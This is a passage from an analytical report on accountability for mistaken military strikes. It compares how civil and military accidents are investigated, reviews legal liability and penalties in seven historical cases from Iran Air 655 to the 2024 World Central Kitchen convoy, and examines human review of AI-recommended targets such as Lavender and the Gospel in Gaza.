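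This charge may also favour senior officers. The targeting officer had a written instruction to open a photograph, and prosecutors can use a log to prove that she didn't. The general's duty was to exercise sound judgement about a whole system, and he can argue that he had many other reports to read. He may have contributed more to the deaths, yet the targeting officer is much easier to convict. To correct this, a force could give generals specific written duties too, such as signing for a program's known error rate before deploying it.

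Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) objects that the law leaves the final operator answerable for recommendations that the operator lacked the time or information to contest. This objection overstates the criminal risk, because an officer who could not have known the truth has a good defence, but it is more accurate about the disciplinary risk. Hathaway, who alone wrote the reform proposals in Hathaway and Khan, doubts that more prosecutions would help, since punishing individuals does not repair a faulty system. She would rather oblige states to correct systems that repeatedly produce the same mistakes. Unlike Perrow, she and Khan consider such mistakes avoidable.

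### Who investigates

Investigators have to find out what happened before anyone can apply these rules. The BEA's inquiry into Air France 447 followed Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for investigating civil aircraft accidents. The U.S. Army commonly investigates mistaken strikes under Army Regulation 15-6.

| | Annex 13 investigation | Army Regulation 15-6 inquiry |
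|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Normally the state where the crash happened, through an independent authority | A commander, who appoints an officer or a board |
| Purpose | To prevent accidents, and not to apportion blame or liability | To establish facts and recommend action, which may include discipline |
| Outside participants | The states that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may send representatives | None by right |
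| Who settles the findings | The investigating authority | The approving commander, who may reject or change them |
| Publication | A public final report, within a year if possible | No general duty to publish; released versions often have deletions |

A commander can choose an investigator from outside the unit, and a general from outside the chain of command involved is leading the inquiry into the Minab strike. This protects the inquiry from pressure by the people under investigation, but less so from the wider military's interest in protecting its reputation and its software. Kumar adds that earlier American inquiries focused on whether troops had followed the rules of engagement and did not investigate possible war crimes.

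Witnesses also have more reason to speak openly in an aviation accident investigation than in a military one. Annex 13 restricts the release of cockpit recordings and witness statements, though a national authority can allow their release for a trial. If an officer tells an army investigator that she looked at a target's file for 20 seconds, that statement may be used as evidence to reprimand her.

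The Protocol provides for an international fact-finding commission of 15 members. To investigate, the commission generally needs the consent of the states concerned, given either in advance or for the particular case, and it cannot publish its findings unless all the parties ask it to. Médecins Sans Frontières asked the commission to investigate after American aircraft bombed its hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, but neither the American nor the Afghan government consented.

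### Why foreign victims seldom reach a court

Article 91 of the Protocol makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". It does not require anyone to identify a guilty officer. But the article does not create a court where victims can claim compensation, and existing courts are mostly closed to them.

Victims who sue in their own country's courts face sovereign immunity, the rule that one state's courts do not try another state for its official acts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity in Italian courts even for wartime atrocities by German forces. Victims who sue the government in the United States need Congress's permission. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that permission for many injuries caused by official negligence, but it excludes claims that arise from combatant activities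 in wartime or in a foreign country. A separate statute lets the military pay foreigners for some accidental damage, but not for damage from combat.

Courts may also decide that judges should not rule on such strikes. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that officials had linked to chemical weapons. The owners sued, saying the officials were wrong. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case as a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress.

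The software company has been a more promising defendant since the Supreme Court decided *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* in April 2026. A Taliban operative working for a contractor had blown himself up at an American base in Afghanistan, badly injuring a soldier, Winston Hencely. The army blamed the contractor's poor supervision, but a lower court dismissed Hencely's lawsuit because it arose from combatant activities under military command. The justices held, by six votes to three, that the exception for combatant activities protects the government's own decisions and does not cover a contractor that departed from the government's instructions.

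The older government-contractor defence still protects a supplier if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of the dangers. It generally does not cover a stock product or a defect that the specifications did not address. A commercial image classifier sold unchanged to the army for targeting looks like a stock product, whereas a supplier that tuned a targeting model to the army's written requirements and disclosed its error rate may be protected.

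Hencely was an American soldier suing over a failure of supervision, and the lower court had found that his claims would not require judges to assess military decisions. A lawsuit by the family of someone killed by a missile would be hard to decide without assessing them. The supplier would argue that a trained officer had reviewed and approved the AI's recommendation, so the court would have to examine what she saw and why she accepted it. A Congressional Research Service summary of the ruling (2026) reports that the dissenting justices had a similar fear, that contractors would blame the military and lawyers would demand sensitive documents. It adds that Congress could restore the wider immunity by statute.

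### What current policy requires of the human

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It sets no minimum time for reviewing a target and does not require a person to approve each one. A weapon may select its own targets if it passes the required reviews. The directive governs weapon systems, so a program that only recommends targets to military staff can fall largely outside it, even though its recommendations may determine who is killed.

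According to Filler, the American and several allied militaries increasingly share his view that commanders can exercise control before a strike, when they set a system's limits. This view assigns responsibility to the people who make the important choices, but it works only if someone records those choices and examines them after a bad strike. The political direction in 2026 has been towards speed. Völkerrechtsblog quotes Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, promising to remove "bureaucratic barriers" and create an "AI-first" force. Kumar notes that Hegseth has also replaced the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force.

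Allies use similar wording with different emphases. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care and for clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, supported the stronger phrase "meaningful human control". Australia published a defence AI policy in March 2026, but it contains no operational standard, according to the article. In the article's hypothetical example, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to approve a target that an ally's software has recommended, and he has to ask his lawyer whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies.

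Its proposed remedies include a second approver for higher-risk AI recommendations and a short script of legal questions, including what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. Cummings, who wanted fewer people in each decision, might object that a second approver lets the first one relax. These written steps could still prevent some mistakes, but they would also create new duties that an officer could neglect, which would make dereliction easier to prove against the person at the screen.

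### Making the state pay

In her 2016 article *War Torts*, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could cause what look like war crimes without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She proposed that states be liable for the resulting serious violations of the law of war. A tort is a wrong for which the law awards compensation, whether or not it is also a crime. In a 2022 article of the same title, she proposed that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful acts of war.

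Secrecy is a serious objection to the 2016 version, because a claimant who must prove a violation needs to know what was in the target file. The 2022 version largely avoids this problem. A family would have to show that the state's missile killed their relatives, which they can often do from fragments and photographs, without the target file. Some attacks would remain hard to attribute, especially where several air forces use the same weapons.

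The operational objection is that commanders might hesitate to order lawful attacks if each one required compensation. That is partly the purpose, since a force that pays for its errors has a reason to spend more on checking. The effect would depend on who pays. Payments from the general treasury might not change a targeting cell's decisions, while payments from the command's own budget could make an officer reluctant to strike even urgent targets. An enemy might also place civilians near its forces to increase the compensation owed. The Protocol already forbids this, and a compensation scheme could require the state that did it to pay a share.

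Consent is a greater obstacle than either. States would have to create the tribunal and submit to it, and the most active military powers have the most to lose. They may prefer to keep making voluntary payments without admitting fault. War torts would also pay relatives without necessarily giving them the explanation that Sparrow thought they deserved. But they would remove one incentive to blame the operator, because the state would owe the same amount whether or not she had made a mistake.

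### An investigator outside the chain of command

An independent body modelled on civil aviation's accident investigators could supply the explanation. Just Security argues that international law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations, and calls for an independent, public inquiry into Minab. A permanent body could go beyond single cases, but it would need the power to demand target files, software logs and orders because its staff could rarely visit sites in enemy territory.

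Armed forces would object that a report might reveal what their sensors can see or how they choose targets. Investigators with security clearances could read the full record and publish a shorter account. Readers would have to take that account partly on trust, but the investigators' careers would not depend on what they found. Operational need is a better argument for delaying investigations or limiting their number. No agency could examine a thousand strikes a day in the middle of a war, so it would have to concentrate on those with many civilian deaths and perhaps sample the rest.

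After a serious crash of one of its aircraft, the US Air Force can run two inquiries. A safety board takes confidential statements that commanders may not use for discipline, and a separate accident board writes a public report. Neither board is independent, since both belong to the air force, but they show that a military can separate learning from an accident from punishing people for it, and still do both. This arrangement would be harder to defend for strikes, because victims' families might see confidentiality as protection for the people who killed their relatives. A prosecutor would therefore need to be free to gather the same evidence separately, as French judges did after Air France 447.

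A permanent investigative agency could also connect cases, as people eventually did with the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX. An army inquiry into one strike may find an officer who missed an outdated database entry, while an agency with access to hundreds of files could find how many other officers had approved targets from the same database.

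## Who was punished after earlier mistaken military attacks

Armed forces have seldom punished anyone severely for a mistaken attack, even when their own investigators found serious errors. Of seven well-documented attacks between 1988 and 2024, four led to no announced penalty. The other three led mostly to reprimands, though a few people lost their posts. No criminal conviction over any of the seven is on public record. None of the attacks is known to have involved a modern AI decision-support system, but four of them resemble AI-assisted targeting more closely than a reactor accident does. In three of these, automated air defences fired the missiles, and in the fourth, outdated databases did not show that the target was an embassy.

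### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and displays that tracks aircraft and guides missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could compare the system's recordings with what the crew had reported. His findings are in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988).

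| | What the crew reported or believed | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An F-14 fighter sending a military code | An aircraft sending a civilian code |
| Altitude at launch | About 7,800 feet and falling | About 12,950 feet and rising |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Route | Off the usual commercial path | Inside its assigned airway, about three nautical miles from the centre |

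The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. Iran had recently moved F-14s there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible air threat about four minutes before he decided to fire. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard to use the other that loose equipment fell in the command centre.

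The sailor in charge of identification mistakenly announced that the airliner was an F-14, probably because of a setting on one device. To read an aircraft's code, he had to set a receiver to the right distance. The setting did not follow the aircraft automatically, and after setting it as the airliner left Bandar Abbas, he did not change it for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thought the receiver had picked up a military plane still on the ground, and that the weather had contributed by carrying radio signals unusually far.

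The altitude error is harder to explain. A petty officer kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, though his own screen would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that, under stress, he had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". One supervisor later recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the airliner didn't reach that altitude until 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

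Rogers's main adviser on air defence, a mid-ranking lieutenant commander, passed these reports on without checking the screen in front of him. The Pentagon removed the adviser's name from the released report, but the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identified him as Commander Lustig. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that Lustig's last report "may have been pivotal".

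This was close to the opposite of automation bias, since the officers trusted their colleagues over correct data from the machine. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system alone. But that was difficult, because the large screens Rogers used could not show altitude and he depended on people reading it from smaller consoles. Fogarty called Aegis's performance "excellent" and said it had functioned as designed, then asked the navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the receiver follow its target. As with the certified autopilots that Elish discusses, a system could be judged to work correctly even though its design had contributed to human error.

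The early public account also directed blame away from Aegis. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described the navy's fear that the disaster would discredit the system and reported, based on leaks, that the inquiry was blaming the operators.

A nearby frigate, the *Sides*, provides a rough test of what other trained people would have done. Its captain tracked the same aircraft and judged it harmless, and members of his crew were shouting about a commercial airliner. That counts against the *Vincennes* crew. One of them also told Rogers that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. But the *Sides* was not in a gun battle, and the airliner was not heading straight for it.

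Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no discipline, but Crist, who had appointed him, sent Lustig a non-punitive letter of censure, a private warning that stays out of an officer's permanent record. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that Lustig was not culpable and that so much publicity would defeat the purpose of a private letter. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the letter withdrawn. Nobody in the navy was disciplined, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported.

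Crowe instead gave Iran the principal responsibility, because its gunboats had started the fight and its controllers had let an airliner fly into it. He also called the airliner's failure to answer radio warnings "significantly negligent". Fogarty had been less harsh on the pilot, who he thought was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the emergency frequency. He also thought the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were addressed to. Crowe had reason to want the matter settled, because his own first account had wrongly described the airliner as diving and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. After a mistaken attack, officials can blame the enemy, which is not possible after most civil accidents. Here Crowe's criticism extended to the airliner's pilot, who had died and could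 not respond.

The navy later gave Rogers the Legion of Merit for his period in command and Lustig a commendation medal. The careers of these two officers, the most closely involved in the error, appear to have suffered little official damage. In 1996, eight years after the attack, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

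During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries killed three allied airmen in two incidents. The Patriot crews believed software that had misidentified what it was tracking, unlike the *Vincennes* crew, who had misreported correct data.

On the night of 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they took to be self-defence. Both airmen died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several failures that had to coincide:

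- The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, and so was much broader than the threat from Iraq required.
- The Tornado's identification transponder had probably lost power, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second method of identifying friendly aircraft.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.

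The British board also criticised the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before the system fired. Hawley, an army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that this precaution contributed to the next death. On 2 April 2003 radar interference produced a false missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes that there was no missile where the interceptor was sent, and that it homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The plane's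 pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

Central Command gave a different account. According to its summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, grew more confident as their reports agreed, and fired on the centre's order. In this account the tactical director approved a launch on bad information, whereas in the other he did not realise that he was launching anything, though the log would record a human order in both cases.

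Both accounts leave open why trained people trusted the tracks. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces that trust to training and culture years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had also encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question". Hawley had warned of the danger in an unpublished 1992 paper, and one of the army's investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. He cautioned against putting too much blame on operators who had done what the army trained them to do.

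Mistakes were also likely because enemy missiles were so rare compared with coalition flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements with enemy ballistic missiles during about 41,000 coalition flights. If the software mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of the alarms would be wrong. A crew trained mainly on real attacks would have had little idea how often alarms were false. The same arithmetic applies to targeting software that searches a city where almost everyone is a civilian.

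Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and no one faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, an army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered the recommendation an obvious case of hindsight bias. In December 2004, more than 20 months after the shootdown, Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, an air force veteran, agreed and told the newspaper that he did not hold the crews responsible.

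The consequences fell more on the Patriot system than on its operators. After White's death the air force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, which in Hawley's view removed Patriot from combat. The army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications, and the Defense Science Board called for more human control. Of the seven attacks, this one came closest to having the machine blamed, but neither the manufacturer nor the officials who had left known faults uncorrected were penalised. Hawley was also sceptical about human control, writing that the military could meet its own requirement for it with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

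The *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns suggest that punishment did not depend on whether the human or the machine was right. Investigators excused both officers who had passed on reports that the machine contradicted and crews who had trusted the machine too much. In each case, they thought the operators had acted reasonably given what they believed during a few hurried minutes.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

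On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was a military procurement office about 300 metres away. This case is closer to planned AI-assisted targeting because the people who chose the target had weeks to check it.

The CIA had nominated the target, which it did not normally do alone. Its director explained the error to Congress in July 1999 (Tenet (1999), in *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*). An intelligence officer knew the office's street address but not its coordinates, so he estimated its position from maps, using a method the military teaches for land navigation. The method gives only an approximate location, and it led him to the embassy. Nobody at the three CIA meetings held to review the proposal asked how he had found the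 building.

Later checks could not catch the mistake because they relied on the same information. Reviewers at the US European Command and the Joint Staff compared the target's coordinates with a database entry that an analyst had made from the original file, so the two agreed. The lists of protected sites still showed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles from its new building. American officials had visited the new building, but nobody had updated the databases. Tenet admitted that agencies treated database upkeep as unrewarding work and cut it first when money was short. Outdated records became an issue again after the 2026 strike on a school at Minab.

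One officer suspected a mistake. He had heard about the nomination by chance and remembered that the procurement office was a block away from the building nominated as the target. He telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike, then left for a training course. When he came back and learned that the building was on that night's list, the aircraft was already on its way. He reached people in Europe, but they thought he was saying that the building was still a legitimate target, even if it was not the headquarters.

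Tenet told Congress that "ultimate responsibility" for the intelligence failure was his, and that no single person or organisation had caused it. He remained director until 2004. The CIA's internal memo *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) shows that by October an accountability board had begun to review the staff whom the agency's inspector general had named. In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one employee, described as mid-level in Swan's *CIA-Embassy* (2000). Six others received penalties ranging from oral warnings to letters of reprimand, according to The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing*. They included a senior official and four managers. Tenet praised the officer who had raised the alarm.

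The dismissed employee comes closest to being a scapegoat in any of the seven attacks. He lost his job over an error that, by Tenet's account, several reviews and databases had failed to catch, while Tenet, who accepted responsibility as director, kept his. But the CIA also penalised people more senior than those who made the original mistake, which scapegoating alone would not explain. The announced penalties covered only CIA staff, even though military reviewers had also missed the error. At least one CIA operative thought the agency should have held more senior people responsible. The Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable* reports that he said in a lawsuit that his boss could have prevented the bombing by consulting people who knew Belgrade. His lawyers said the agency had "falsely blamed" mid- and lower-ranking staff.

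The victims had the support of a powerful government. *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000) reports that the United States made what it called a voluntary humanitarian payment of $4.5 million to the bereaved families and 27 injured people, and agreed to seek $28 million for the damaged embassy. The report's abstract gives the payment as $44.5 million, apparently a misprint.

### Kunduz, Kabul and the World Central Kitchen convoy

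On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew were looking for a building that Taliban fighters had seized. They had taken off in a hurry without the list of protected sites, and a communications failure prevented them from receiving it in flight. When they entered the target's coordinates, the aircraft's sensors pointed to an empty field, so they searched for a building that matched the verbal description and chose the hospital. A headquarters received the hospital's coordinates shortly before the crew opened fire but did not recognise them.

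Central Command penalised 16 people, including a general. It suspended one officer from command and sent him out of Afghanistan, and the others received reprimands, counselling or retraining. Central Command said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The penalties reached further up and across the chain of command than in any of the earlier cases. A reprimand can end an officer's chances of promotion, but Médecins Sans Frontières considered the penalties far too light for 42 deaths.

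No one was punished for the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, three days after a bombing at the city's airport. The strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid group, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Analysts had followed his car for about eight hours and mistook his errands for preparations for another attack. The Pentagon defended the strike for more than two weeks, until journalists' investigations had undermined its account. The air force's inspector general found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law, and in December Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice not to discipline anyone.

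Israel acted much faster after its drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in Gaza on 1 April 2024. The drone team believed that gunmen were in the convoy and hit three cars one after another. The charity had agreed its route with the military, but that information did not reach the drone team. Four days later the army removed a major and a reserve colonel from their posts and reprimanded three of their superiors, up to the general in charge of the southern front. Six of the victims held foreign passports, and their governments were demanding an explanation.

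### Penalties compared

| Attack | Deaths | Main official explanation | Announced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | Crew errors under stress, and Iran's conduct | None; Carlucci withdrew a lieutenant commander's letter of censure |
| Belgrade embassy, 1999 | 3 | Poor method of locating the target, old databases, weak review | One mid-level CIA employee dismissed; six others warned or reprimanded |
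| Tornado, 2003 | 2 | Failed transponder, broad software criteria, training and rules | None |
| F/A-18, 2003 | 1 | Operators mistook a jet for a missile | None, though an army board had recommended one reprimand |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | 42 | Human errors, with equipment failures contributing | 16 people, up to a general; one suspended from command |
| Kabul drone strike, 2021 | 10 | Confirmation bias and poor communication | None |
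| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | 7 | Misidentification and breaches of procedure | Two officers removed from their posts; three senior commanders reprimanded |

Of the four outcomes, blame falling on nobody best describes who was punished. The other common result was mild administrative penalties for middle ranks and a few generals. The sailor who misread the altitude, the crews who fired the Patriots and the pilots who bombed the embassy received no announced penalty. These cases offer little support for a moral crumple zone if the term requires punishment. The *Vincennes* crew does qualify, at least in the first weeks, under a definition that requires only public blame.

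Commanders and the state accepted some responsibility, but mostly through statements, such as Tenet's to Congress, and payments, such as those over Iran Air 655. Officials announced penalties for generals only after the Kunduz and World Central Kitchen attacks.

Punishment has not closely tracked the number of deaths. The captain of the *Vincennes* kept his command after the ship killed 290 people. In December 2024 another American cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down a US Navy Super Hornet over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected safely, but the navy relieved Captain Justin Hodges of command the next month, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Investigators concluded that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that they found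 his decision to fire neither reasonable nor prudent, given the information he had.

Rogers had also misunderstood what was in the air and received poor help from his team, yet Crowe thought it reasonable, even necessary, for him to rely on them. The cases differ in many ways, including that Rogers was in the middle of a gun battle. But both captains commanded the same class of ship and made similar mistakes, and their reviewers reached opposite conclusions about how much a captain should find out for himself. A targeting officer or commander who relies on software could face the same uncertainty about how much to check personally.

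### Whether "human error" spared the institution

The *Vincennes* inquiry partly supports Perrow's expectation that owners will prefer to attribute accidents to operator error. Officials traced the disaster to the crew's mistakes, defended Aegis and shielded the cruiser's deployment to the Gulf from criticism. But they also excused the crew by attributing the mistakes to combat stress. Because an honest mistake is rarely a crime, this explanation protected the crew as well as the institution.

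An airline would find it harder to excuse a pilot's mistake as understandable. Passengers' families can sue the airline whether it excuses or blames the pilot. Armed forces are largely immune from such lawsuits over combat, so they have less need to blame an operator. Punishing one may also make other operators hesitate to fire when their ship is really under attack.

Blaming the system can have the same effect. After the Kabul strike, officials described a breakdown in process, and nobody was punished. Hawley's explanation of the Patriot shootdowns is far more thorough and probably right, but it spreads responsibility over so many designers, trainers and commanders, across 25 years, that none of them looks very guilty. An inquiry that goes beyond human error may be fairer to the operator, but it may still leave nobody else accountable for the deaths.

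The penalties after Belgrade, Kunduz and the World Central Kitchen attack show that institutions sometimes act against individuals. In all three cases the victims had influential defenders: the Chinese government, an international medical charity, and several of Israel's allies. Outside pressure cannot be the whole explanation, since no one was penalised over the Tornado despite the British government's interest. But the Tornado's crew and White were killed by battery crews who believed they were acting in self-defence, whereas someone had chosen to attack the embassy, the hospital and the convoy, which may have made those mistakes harder to excuse. The Kabul strike was also deliberate, but officials defended it as an attempt to stop an imminent bombing.

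### What seven cases cannot settle

Seven attacks are too few to separate these explanations. Six involved American forces, and they cover 36 years in which weapons, rules and public expectations changed. They are also among the most famous mistakes of their kind, so they cannot show how often armed forces punish anyone for such mistakes.

Some penalties never become public. Non-punitive letters are meant to be private, and Lustig's is known only because the Pentagon released the correspondence. The US Navy said that it had taken "appropriate accountability actions" over the *Gettysburg* and the strike group's other mishaps, but officials declined to specify any beyond the captain's removal. An officer who is not reprimanded may still be passed over for promotion, and promotion boards do not explain their decisions. "No penalty" in the table therefore means only that no penalty was announced.

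Less famous strikes appear to lead to punishment even more rarely. In 2021 *The New York Times* published more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's confidential assessments of reported civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria, none of which recorded a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action. The military wrote most of these documents to decide whether a report of deaths was credible, so they would not necessarily mention a later reprimand. But they also show that in most cases the military never interviewed survivors or visited the site, which left it little chance of learning about any mistakes.

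## Human review of AI-recommended targets in Gaza and Somalia

Outsiders have studied two campaigns in which software helped armed forces find targets. In Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers told a reporter that they spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person a program had marked as a militant before approving them as a target. The Israeli military disputes this account. In Somalia, documented civilian deaths from alleged American strikes more than tripled after Project Maven's image-recognition software arrived, although the rules for strikes had also changed. As of early December 2026, public records showed no case of either military blaming an identifiable operator for attacking an AI-recommended target.

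### Lavender and the Gospel

Human Rights Watch (2024) studied two targeting programs, Lavender and the Gospel, using press reports, interviews and material that Israeli officers had published. Lavender gives residents of Gaza a score for how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers set the score above which a person can become a target. The Gospel searches surveillance data for structures to target, namely tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Intelligence analysts have described power targets as civilian structures that the military attacks to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracks phones and alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home.

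Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender relies on a method called positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers give the program data on people the military already suspects, and it searches the rest of the population for people who resemble them. Yossi Sariel, who headed Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, described a similar "target machine" in a 2021 book. The machine's warning signs included sharing a chat group with a suspect and repeatedly changing phones, though a militant's civilian relatives might also do both.

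These tools greatly increased the supply of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that one system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, whereas the military used to produce about 50 a year. Two months into the next war, Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), and the military said that AI had helped select many of them.

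### Twenty seconds per target

Most of what is known about the human review comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. The military gave its account in a written reply to the Guardian.

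| | The officers' account | The military's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack |
| The reviewer's job | Often about 20 seconds per target, to check that the person was male | Analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition |
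| Errors | About 10% of cases | No figure given |
| Civilian deaths allowed | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant; on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander | Commanders weigh each strike individually and reject those with excessive expected harm |

The officers said the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found the program right about 90% of the time. From then on, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the program had marked someone. They checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings and a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check could not catch a man marked by mistake because he had the same name as a militant or had been given a militant's old phone.

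At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone listed.

The program's errors may have mattered less to civilians than the number of deaths that commanders were willing to accept. Among 100 junior suspects, about ten would be the wrong people. Under the reported limits, officers could have accepted the deaths of 1,500 to 2,000 bystanders to kill all 100, though actual deaths may have been far lower. A reviewer who caught all ten errors would still have left the other 90 strikes subject to the same limits.

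The officers also said that for junior targets the army dropped its usual check on whom a strike had killed. The reviewers therefore had no way to discover their mistakes, like the drone operators in the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, who never learned which of their answers were correct.

Six anonymous officers are a small sample, and their testimony mainly concerns the first weeks of the war. They also had a reason to play down their own part. One said he trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had just lost a friend, and that "the machine did it coldly". This resembles the moral buffer that Cummings described, in which users feel that the automation is in charge. But the officers also admitted approving killings with hardly any checking, and they had no obvious reason to invent that.

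Other reporting supports part of the intelligence officers' account. In December 2024 *The New York Times* described an order from the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, but said it had followed the law. The evidence for the limit on civilian deaths is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 20-second reviews or the 10% error rate, which rest mainly on the intelligence officers' word.

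### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) says it has no AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts whether someone is one. That is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation, which Human Rights Watch examined, where the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch thinks this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

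The military describes what its directives require of analysts, and that description can be accurate even if many analysts ignored the directives in October 2023. The two accounts conflict, however, on whether the army itself waived the checks. The army could help settle this by publishing the instructions then in force or a week of review logs. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems, but concludes from the available evidence that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

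In 2023, the military's website also described the Gospel's goal as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. That goal is sensible for the program's engineers but bad for its reviewers, because an officer who knows that disagreement counts as a failure has a reason to agree, and review adds no protection if the officer always agrees.

### Later evidence and the lack of cases

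In April 2025 *The New York Times* reported that an AI tool for analysing phone calls had helped Israel locate Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, in October 2023. The strike that followed killed him. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, counted more than 125 civilians killed in the same strike. The military had found the man it was looking for, so a more careful check of his identity would not have saved the civilians.

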